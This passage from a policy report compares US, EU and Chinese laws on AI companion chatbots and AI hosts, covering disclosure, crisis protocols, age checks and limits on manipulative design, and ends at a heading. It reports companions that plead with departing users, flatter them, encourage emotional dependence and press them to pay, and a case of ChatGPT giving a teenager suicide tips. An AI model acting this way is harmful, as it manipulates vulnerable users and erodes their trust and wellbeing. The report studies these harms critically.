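American state legislatures have also focused on children. By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on "companion chatbots", a legal term that covers companion apps and probably some general assistants. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares all twelve.

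### What the twelve laws require

Every law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Some require this only at the start of a conversation, while others require repeated notices during a long one. Washington also requires operators to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to users of any age.

Every law also requires a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting when a user mentions suicide or self-harm and referring them to help such as a hotline. Operators usually can't offer a chatbot in the state without one. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require the response to escalate if a user keeps showing signs of crisis. The crisis protocol is the easiest duty to justify, because some people will tell a companion chatbot about suicidal thoughts that they hide from everyone else.

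All the states except New York and Rhode Island added further protections for minors. Operators must generally take "reasonable measures" to block sexual content, avoid manipulative engagement (such as awarding points for chatting) and prevent emotional dependence, for instance by stopping a companion from discouraging a child who wants to ask an adult for help. Many must also give parents some controls. In most states these duties apply only if the operator knows, or has grounds to believe, that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it.

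Connecticut forbids an operator to offer minors a companion chatbot if the operator could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. This test is very hard for a language model to meet, because a determined teenager can get almost any model to give a bad response. Requiring operators to take "reasonable measures" is probably better, as long as a regulator checks what they do.

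### California's SB 243

SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It was the first of these laws with protections specifically for young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

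The definition depends on what a system can do and not on how the operator markets it. Two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. That seems right, given how many people treated GPT-4o as a friend. SB 243 excludes three kinds of system:

- bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service or research
- video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and not about topics such as self-harm
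- voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to stir the user's emotions

An operator must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also have a crisis protocol and publish the details. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the companion is an AI and take reasonable measures against sexual content. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor to take a break and repeat that the companion is not human.

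These duties cover honesty and emergencies but do little to limit how operators use attachment. Adults who download Replika know it is an AI, so the operator may owe them no notice. SB 243 does not stop a chatbot from pleading with a user who says goodbye. A teenager who opens an app for 50 minutes five times a day never sees the three-hour reminder.

SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Suppose that a 15-year-old chats for seven hours without a break on each of 30 days, and an operator that knows her age never sends a reminder. The operator has failed to send two reminders a day, or 60 in all. If a court counted each one as a violation, she could claim $60,000. But the statute doesn't explain how to count violations, and she would first have to show that the missing reminders injured her, which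 would be difficult because there is little evidence that such reminders help.

### Whether the reminders hurt lonely people

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that the reminders that a chatbot is not human may do harm. Someone who feels isolated may feel supported only by their companion chatbot, and repeated reminders could leave them feeling more alone. People who deliberately seek out a chatbot also learn nothing new from the reminders.

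The second point has good support, since the people who stayed to answer Jessie's pleas all knew that Jessie was an AI. The first is plausible but untested. It applies most strongly to New York's older companion law, which requires a notice at the start and then every three hours for users of all ages. It applies less to California's three-hour rule, which covers only known minors, because a 10-year-old may be unsure what a companion is.

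California's reminder also combines a suggestion to take a break with a statement that the companion is an AI, and the two may have different effects. The suggestion could help someone who has lost track of time, even if they already know the companion is an AI. Researchers could randomly assign users to get the suggestion alone, both messages or neither, and measure their time in the app and their loneliness before the next day's chat. Until someone does this, it would be sensible to tell adults plainly at the start that a companion is artificial, answer honestly whenever they ask, and limit later reminders to suggesting a break.

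### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which will replace SB 243's rules for minors. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* records that the bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

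The full text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), comes much closer to regulating attachment. By default, a child may chat for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing any of the following to a child:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
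- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- giving praise that is out of proportion to the context
- presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going

The last item deals with companion chatbots that encourage users to spend more on the companion service, a problem that advertising labels do little to address. It protects only children, but a lonely adult can be just as reluctant to lose a companion over an unpaid subscription.

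Some of these rules have better support than others. Discouraging breaks is hard to defend for any user. The time limits rest on correlations between heavy use and dependence, and a child who reaches the limit can open another company's app. The memory rule has the weakest support, since access to past conversations made little difference to most outcomes in Kirk's month-long trial. But the trial tested adults, and a legislature may reasonably be more cautious with a 12-year-old.

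Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. SB 243's duties to known minors seem to end in January. Unless another law applies, California's children will have neither the old reminders nor the new limits for six months. Operators could avoid this by keeping the reminders until July.

The new law also changes who can recover money. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress and financial harm must exceed $1,000. They can no longer claim a minimum award of $1,000 for breaches of the rules on minors, so the family of the 15-year-old with 60 missing reminders would have to prove the harm she suffered.

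### New York's twelve restricted features

New York goes further in restricting what a companion can say to a child. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" through typed or spoken language. The system doesn't have to seem human or sustain a relationship, so a homework helper can fall under the law. It exempts internal business tools and bots that can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose, such as customer service or technical help.

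For users under 18, the law restricts twelve features. A companion has one of them if it:

1. suggests that it is human or alive, or that it feels human emotions
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
3. offers personal opinions or makes emotional appeals
4. flatters the user or is sycophantic
5. brings up the user's emotions without a prompt
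6. uses health or personal information that it learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
7. deceives minors about being a machine that isn't sentient
8. simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy or isolation, or discourages the user from seeking help
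11. puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

The sponsor had manipulative goodbyes in mind. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that her memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. "Please don't leave, I need you" is plainly an emotional appeal, so a companion can't use it on a child. But "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" doesn't express a feeling or override a guardrail. This kind of plea, the most effective in De Freitas's experiments, might therefore remain legal in New York unless the attorney general bans it by regulation. California's ban on discouraging breaks probably covers it.

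The 12-hour limit on personal information is a more serious problem. It would stop a companion from using a child's secrets to build intimacy or sell something. But if a child says one night that they want to die and returns the next afternoon, the limit, read literally, would also stop the companion from using what they said. A recipe assistant could not account for a peanut allergy that a user mentioned the day before. California's law avoids this by allowing a companion to retain information needed to keep a child safe, and New York should add the same exception.

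### How much praise is flattery

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

Suppose a 13-year-old solves a hard equation and the tutor bot replies, "Brilliant, you worked that out yourself." Flattery usually means insincere or excessive praise, so accurate praise is probably safe in New York. But the statute doesn't define flattery, and a cautious operator might remove all encouragement. California's test is whether praise is disproportionate to the context. Applying it also takes judgement, but it at least clearly allows a bot to tell a child "well done".

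Other parts of the New York list are clear but too broad. A tutor that says it prefers *Macbeth* to *Hamlet* has given a personal opinion, and one that calls itself "your maths tutor" has implied a professional relationship. Neither seems likely to harm anyone. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, objected that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. The group's complaint about breadth is fair, but "ban" overstates the effect on a plain homework helper, because an operator can make one that offers no opinions and doesn't act like a friend. The attorney general can issue regulations, and a list of permitted and forbidden replies would help operators far more than another definition.

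### Age checks for adults

New York still lets adults use companions with all twelve features, but in practice every user gets the children's version until they pass an age check. An operator can provide the features only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't one. An operator that provides them without checking therefore breaks the law even if all its users are adults.

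The operator may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are over 18. It must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. It must normally delete the age data immediately.

California requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the child protections. For apps, operators can mostly rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system collects when someone sets up an account. Eichen and Leong explain that this won't always work in a web browser. The state's proposed rules for such cases allow facial age estimates, identity documents and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether someone is a minor.

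Age checks burden adults. A widower who talks to a companion every night may not want to show his face or passport to the company that stores those conversations. If he lives in New York and refuses, his companion can't say it missed him or bring up what he said about his wife yesterday. To him this would feel much like Replika's change in 2023, when companions suddenly turned cold. Operators had only 65 days between the law's signing and its start date, and they should use the remaining time to warn existing users and offer them an anonymous age check.

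Age checks still seem justified, despite their drawbacks, for apps that sell romance or close friendship, because an operator can't protect children it hasn't identified. The case is weaker for a general assistant that many adults use for spreadsheets, although most of those adults would probably hardly notice if it stopped flattering them.

### Four hosts under the two definitions

The main hosts in this report fit these laws very unevenly.

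| Host | California's SB 243 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Radio host such as Thy | Outside | Outside |
| AI streamer such as Neuro-sama | Unclear | Probably covered |
| Sales host that discusses only its products | Probably outside | Outside |
| Sales host that chats about anything | Unclear | Probably covered |
| Companion app such as Replika | Covered | Covered |

Thy falls outside both laws because she took no input from listeners. The laws in the five states with broader definitions cover bots that simulate human conversation, but they too apply only to systems that converse with users. None of the twelve laws would have required CADA to tell its audience that Thy was artificial.

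Neuro-sama answers viewers, and a fan who pays for messages over several months may have many exchanges with her. California would have to decide whether these exchanges sustain a relationship, and whether someone who watches every day without typing is a "user". New York's definition requires only adaptive responses to inputs, which she gives.

If New York's law does cover Neuro-sama, it would be very awkward to apply, and legislators probably never considered a case like hers. An operator can run a restrained companion for a child and a dramatic one for an adult, but everyone watching a livestream hears the same words. Neuro-sama has argued on air that her emotions are real. To keep such scenes, Vedal would need Twitch to block every New York viewer who hadn't passed an age check, or he would have to make the whole show comply with the children's rules.

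Whether these laws cover the sales hosts depends on how the exemptions are worded. New York exempts a host that gives product information only if it can't discuss anything else. An avatar selling printers on a shopping site would qualify, but one that asks viewers about their day would not. California exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations, and an operator could argue that friendly chat about a viewer's evening is part of selling. Advertising law may still require a label, but it doesn't limit how an operator uses a viewer's fondness for the host.

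Laws written for one-to-one conversation don't cover much of the attachment that people form as members of an audience. A viewer can feel involved just by watching a streamer answer somebody else, and a radio listener can grow fond of a host who never answers anyone. People who only watch or listen have no "interaction" to trigger a three-hour reminder, and they type nothing in which a crisis protocol could detect distress.

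Legislators were right to start with private chat, where a companion can respond to a vulnerable person with no one else present. It would be silly to apply all the companion rules to a breakfast show, but two duties would transfer easily because neither depends on whether the audience can reply. An operator of any lasting AI persona could disclose that the persona is artificial and refrain from presenting a payment as necessary to keep it alive or happy.

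### Free speech

The United States Constitution limits a state's power to restrict or compel what companies say. NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a different law, which requires social media platforms to show mental health warnings. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) writes for the group that the state is forcing websites to act as its mouthpieces. A court had already blocked a similar mandate in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

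A notice that a companion is an AI should be easier to defend than a health warning, because it states a simple fact about the product that the operator doesn't dispute. New York's limits on opinions and emotional appeals are more vulnerable, because they restrict what a system can say on ordinary subjects. The state can reply that it is regulating the design of a product for children and that no person is expressing these opinions. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but the ruling left the question open.

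NetChoice has also challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a law on social media feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). S9051B borrows its age-check methods from that act but has its own fallback standard if those rules are not in effect, so a NetChoice victory wouldn't automatically end age checks for companion chatbots.

### Who enforces the rules

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's S9051B. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order an operator to repay users, give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data along with any algorithm trained on it. The last remedy may worry operators most, because a model can cost far more than a fine. Parents can file a complaint with the attorney general but can't sue under this law. California allows both prosecutors and private individuals to sue, so families there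 have another route if the state is slow or short of staff.

Families sued before most of these laws existed. Character.AI and Google settled several cases over minors' use of chatbots, some of them involving deaths, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial would, but it sets no precedent on operators' duties. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their general consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. If they win, states without a companion chatbot law will have a model to follow.

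The FTC has the widest reach. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, including the Young People's Alliance, asked it to investigate Replika for deceptive marketing and for design that encourages emotional dependence. The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's operator, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The agency issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. It also asked for internal records that outside researchers lack, which could help establish whether an operator designed its companion's pleas or failed to notice them.

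Congress has left most of the rule-making to the states. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objects to states having different rules. A companion that remembers a 16-year-old's worries from last week may be lawful in California if the operator has suitable guardrails, but not in New York. A large company can afford to track each state's rules or apply the strictest one everywhere, while an app of Soulmate's size might have to leave some states. California has eased one burden by exempting operators with under $500 million in annual revenue from its independent child safety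 audits until 2032.

Congress would have to choose a single federal standard before anyone knows which rules work, although one standard would be simpler. From July 2027 California will by default limit how long children can chat with a companion chatbot, while New York will limit what the chatbot can say to them. Researchers could compare teenagers' sleep, loneliness and time with friends in the two states before and after the laws take effect, if they start collecting data before 1 January.

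## Rules in the European Union and China

Unlike the American companion laws, the European Union's rules also apply to broadcasts and videos. They mainly aim to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. China has similar labelling rules, but since July 2026 it has also required operators to respond when users show signs of depending too much on an AI.

### What Article 50 requires

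Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It places duties on the "provider", which develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, and on the "deployer", which uses a system in its work. A companion app's operator is normally a provider, while a shop that rents an avatar for its streams is a deployer. The article contains four duties:

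1. The provider of a system that interacts with people must make sure they know they are interacting with an AI.
2. The provider of a system that generates text, audio, images or video must mark the output so that software can detect where it came from.
3. A deployer must tell people if it uses AI to infer their emotions, or sort them into categories, from biometric data such as a recording of their face.
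4. A deployer must label deep fakes. It must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Lawmakers delayed only the marking duty. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so all four duties applied in full by the first week of December. A large company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two, so an operator with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

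The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. But for AI companions, the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary, because users may become attached or dependent. It sets no interval for them, whereas New York and California set one of three hours. A companion must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs".

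The first duty would not have applied to Thy, because interaction requires a two-way exchange and Thy took no input from listeners. The fourth probably would have. The Commission's definition of a deep fake includes any realistic person who could plausibly exist, if the audience would wrongly take the content for authentic. A cloned voice with a young woman's photograph on the station's website fits that description well.

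The audience must learn that a deep fake is artificial by the time they first see or hear it. If some people are likely to miss the beginning, the deployer should also repeat the notice later where possible, under the guidelines. This is much better than Australia's clause 11, which lets a station put the notice on a website. Channel 4's reveal in the last moments of *Dispatches* would have come too late in the EU.

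### Obvious machines and evident fiction

A provider doesn't have to tell people they are interacting with an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly. There must be "almost no doubt left" about what the person is dealing with, and a provider can't rely on the exception if the public can use the system and the audience includes people, such as children, to whom the AI is less obvious. A coding assistant for professional developers qualifies for the exception, as does a character in a game that plainly has only one human player.

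An AI streamer on an open platform therefore needs a notice that it is an AI, even if nearly every regular viewer already knows. A permanent line in the corner of the screen takes almost no effort to add and helps a nine-year-old who has just found the channel, even if it seems a little silly for Neuro-sama.

The exception for art is weaker. If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. An obviously unrealistic character isn't a deep fake. The Commission's examples include an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese, and a cartoon girl with a turtle on her head probably isn't a deep fake either.

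The Commission specifically rules out this lighter treatment for a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product in a video that only demonstrates the product's functions. So the host who claims to use a face cream every night would need an ordinary, clear label, and the claim itself would have to be dealt with under EU consumer law.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two of the bans could apply to AI hosts. The first covers subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The second covers exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the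 system aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Suppose a regulator wanted to use the first ban against a companion that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" It would have to show three things:

- **The technique is purposefully manipulative.** The operator could reply that nobody designed the plea and that the model learned it from romantic fiction.
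- **It materially distorts behaviour.** In De Freitas's experiment, expressing hurt kept people in the chat for about 26 seconds longer than a plain goodbye did.
- **Significant harm is reasonably likely.** Psychological harm can count, but nobody has shown that pleas cause it. In Kirk's month-long trial, even the warmth that made people more attached had no measurable effect on their emotional health.

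The regulator would probably fail on the third point. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's guidelines on Article 5 list companionship systems designed to make users more engaged as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided the systems don't manipulate or deceive. A regulator could therefore still act against manipulative or deceptive pleas, but building attachment is not enough on its own to trigger the ban.

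Evidence of harm is also hard to collect. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper, Goutbeek (2026) points out that the harm often happens in private conversations, outside the product's intended use, and falls unevenly on users. If a plea badly hurts 300 people out of a million, the average across all users will hardly change. Goutbeek adds that studying these harms in a clinical setting would legally make a chatbot a medical device, which discourages the research that regulators need.

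The high threshold is justified because Article 5 bans a practice outright, and a lower threshold might catch ordinary advertising or a sad film. But the high threshold leaves a large gap in the AI Act between a simple notice and a ban that regulators can seldom use.

### Italy's fine and the Digital Fairness Act

The largest known European penalty against a companion app was imposed under data protection law. Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data in 2023, and in 2025 it fined Replika's operator, Luka, €5 million. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, gives the grounds as poor age verification, an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data and a lack of transparency about how Luka used the data.

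A privacy regulator can act without proving that anyone's mental health suffered, which makes this route much easier than Article 5. The result is also narrower, because Luka could fix all three faults without changing anything Replika says, including the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues later recorded.

The Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the gap. The EU intends it to tackle deceptive or addictive design and personalised practices that exploit users' vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Goutbeek expected the Act in the second half of the year. None of it was in force in December 2026, and Commission proposals usually take well over a year to get through the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

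Goutbeek wants the Act to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes, create a duty of care for such systems, and support independent ratings modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars. He argues that attachment keeps people with an AI much as friends keep them on a social network, so operators have a reason to encourage it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a plan to show advertisements to ChatGPT's free users, which gives it another reason to encourage attachment, because intimate conversations are valuable for targeting.

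The ratings look the most practical of the three. An assessor could repeat De Freitas's test on every popular app and publish how often each one sends users pleading messages. The comparison with cars is weak in one respect, because people check crash ratings before they buy, whereas somebody who has loved a companion for two years won't swap it for a higher-rated one. Ratings would mostly protect new users and put some pressure on operators that want to attract them.

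The advertising restriction is harder to apply to a general assistant, because the same person may ask ChatGPT about a spreadsheet and later about a divorce. To keep advertisements out of only the conversation about the divorce, OpenAI would have to detect that the user was upset.

### China's measures on emotional interaction

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like interactive AI on 27 December 2025. The CAC and four other government departments issued the final version as interim measures on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

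The measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that don't involve such interaction. The draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), did not require the emotional interaction to be continuing. The added requirement probably excludes a shop's chatbot that apologises for a late parcel.

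The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full translation of the final text. These are the rules that matter most for attachment:

- **Design goals.** An operator must not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them dependent.
- **Dependence.** It must not flatter or indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer.
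- **Reminders.** It must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. After every two hours of continuous use it must remind them of the time. If it finds that someone is becoming too dependent, it must tell that person, in a pop-up or another conspicuous way, that AI generated the content.
- **Leaving.** When a user asks to leave, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly. The operator must not hold the user back by continuing the interaction.
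- **Intervention.** If a user's mood swings to an extreme, the system must offer calming words and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life or health is clearly in danger, or they face a serious financial loss, the operator must step in and contact their guardian or emergency contact.
- **Minors.** Operators may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other services of this kind.

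China's rule on leaving covers the companion apps' pleas more clearly than any of the other laws. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" might fall outside New York's law, but it continues the interaction after a user has tried to leave, which China forbids. A regulator doesn't need to prove that the user was harmed or that anybody intended the plea. Whether "gtg" counts as a request to leave is less certain, because the text mentions keywords without defining them. An operator could avoid this uncertainty by having its companion simply say goodbye whenever a user does.

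The rule on design goals will be harder to enforce. Few companies would write down that they want to replace their users' friends, and a popular AI companion may replace them unintentionally. The same measures also encourage operators to develop companionship for elderly people. If a widow's children live 1,000 kilometres away, it may be hard to distinguish keeping her company from substituting for the human contact she lacks.

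China's fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, an operator that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if someone's life or health suffers. Regulators can also order the service to shut down, and app stores must remove or refuse apps that break the rules. A large operator probably worries far more about a shutdown or removal from app stores than about the fine.

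### Labels, digital humans and livestream selling

China regulated synthetic media before it regulated attachment. Since 10 January 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) has governed "deep synthesis", the generation of text, voices, images and virtual people. It may cover virtual idol apps, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Separate measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata.

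China's rules on livestream e-commerce, which took effect in February 2026, also require sellers that use an AI-generated presenter to keep telling viewers this throughout the stream, which helps those who join partway through. The rules would now apply to an avatar like Luo Yonghao's. The measures on emotional interaction probably wouldn't, as long as the avatar only sells products.

The CAC has also drafted rules for "digital virtual humans" in general. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as covering the middle ground between chat services and physical robots. They were still a consultation draft when the four lawyers wrote the paper in April 2026.

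### A streamer with a million attached viewers

A hypothetical cartoon streamer, openly artificial and much like Neuro-sama, has a million registered viewers in the EU and another million in China. Many are fond of the character, and some watch every day.

| Matter | European Union | China, if the measures cover the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that the streamer is AI | Required, although most viewers know | Required |
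| Reminders during long viewing | Probably needed, at no fixed interval | After every two hours of continuous use |
| A viewer who seems dependent | No specific duty | A conspicuous reminder that AI generated the content |
| A viewer in danger | No specific duty in the AI Act | Help, and a call to a guardian or emergency contact |
| Emotional pressure to spend | Banned only if significant harm is reasonably likely | Banned if it manipulates users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests |
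| Size of the audience | No extra duty | A safety assessment at a million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

In the EU, the operator could meet nearly all its duties with a permanent caption, an occasional spoken reminder and an invisible mark in the video. These duties would apply even if it was based in London, because the AI Act covers foreign providers whose output people use in the EU. The operator could then run a countdown for weeks and let the character beg for more time. Fans who spend $15 on the countdown are unlikely to suffer significant harm, and a regulator would find it difficult to identify the few who spend their rent money.

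China's rules would require far more, but they may not apply to AI streamers. A companion has a continuing exchange with each user, whereas a streamer may answer a given viewer twice a year. In *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), Rahmat Lim & Partners interpreted the draft as aimed at virtual idols as well as companions, which suggests that a performer with a large audience could count. If the rules cover Neuro-sama's stream, it is unclear whether the ban on virtual relatives for minors would affect her, since many of her fans call her an "electronic daughter".

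It is also unclear who would have to comply. The streaming platform can see when each viewer arrived and show a pop-up to one person, but the streamer's operator can do neither. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for leaving the definitions and the regulated parties vague, and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. For livestreams, it would make sense for the platform to handle the timed reminders and for the operator to answer for what the character says.

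### The price of looking for dependence

To remind the dependent viewers, someone first has to work out who they are. Suppose that 2% of the million Chinese viewers, or 20,000 people, are dependent in a way that harms them. A system finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which would be quite good for a judgement about somebody's inner life:

- dependent viewers flagged: 0.80 × 20,000 = 16,000
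- other viewers flagged: 0.05 × 980,000 = 49,000

Three-quarters of the 65,000 people flagged would not be dependent. The system would have to analyse the habits, and probably the messages, of all one million viewers to produce this list. It would still be poor at assessing people who watch for six hours a night and never send a message.

A mistaken pop-up is only a nuisance, but a mistaken call to a user's mother could reveal that the user talks to an AI about their marriage. Operators must collect an emergency contact or similar details when people register, so adults could be affected too. People who fear such a call may stop confiding in the companion, including some who have nobody else to tell.

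In City-Yuwa's translation, the measures require operators to protect users' data, let users copy and delete their conversations, and get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information. Operators generally can't pass conversations to third parties without clear consent. But the article that forbids operators to encourage dependence also forbids content that incites subversion of the state or goes against "core socialist values", so operators have to screen the same intimate conversations for both. Officials can also inspect these conversations. A user who trusts an operator to notice their loneliness may still not want it to keep a record that the police could ask for.

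The EU doesn't require this kind of surveillance or prevent operators from choosing it. Its rules on emotion recognition cover only biometric data, a gap that the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) criticises. The operator of a companion that infers sadness from someone's typed messages therefore has no duty under Article 50 to tell them so, although general data protection law still applies.

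China's remedy for dependence also seems too weak to justify the monitoring. An operator that identifies a dependent user has to remind them that AI generated the content, which nearly all of them already know. The two-hour reminder and the right to leave are easier to justify, because an operator needs only a timer for the first and a list of farewell phrases for the second. The case for reading messages is much stronger when a user says outright that they want to die. An operator could limit its screening to such statements, delete the results quickly and keep them from the staff who sell subscriptions.

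## Proposals for duties of loyalty and care

Most of the laws now in force require operators to disclose that a host is artificial, respond to emergencies and protect children. Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that an operator that encourages attachment owes adults more than this. They variously warn that an operator may profit from a person's loneliness, influence them in ways they would reject, or use what they have confided against them. A radio station can't do the last of these, because its listeners haven't confided in the presenter.

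### Profiting from loneliness

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that companion apps can exploit lonely people. Their title adapts "cruel optimism", the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. The argument has three premises:

1. Many people come to a companion app because they lack company.
2. The operator earns more if they go on needing the app.
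3. The operator designs the companion in ways that deepen the need, for instance by having it agree with everything they say.

If all three are true, the operator gains from a need it has made worse, which is wrong even if users enjoy the conversations. Muldoon and Parke add that the operator alone controls the relationship, and that easy conversation with a machine may leave people less able to cope with friends who disagree with them.

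The first premise is well supported, and Replika's operator appears to be aware of it. According to Muldoon and Parke, the company has aimed advertisements at lonely men and people who experienced childhood trauma. The second premise is plausible, though the sums per user are small. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. Someone who talks for two hours a day would bring in about $110 a year instead of $22, which gives companies a strong reason to start selling advertisements.

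The third premise is the weakest. In the month-long British trial, warm models made people more attached but not measurably lonelier, and chatting with a companion does bring some relief. The evidence better supports a milder charge, that operators profit from a need their products ease for a while but leave largely unchanged. Painkiller makers do the same, and we don't usually call it exploitation unless they exaggerate the benefits or raise prices when the pain is worst.

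Muldoon and Parke describe companion app users who received a voice message they had to pay to hear, with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time". The operator created a moment of closeness in order to charge for it, which is exploitative whether or not the user becomes lonelier over the following year.

### Influence that users would reject

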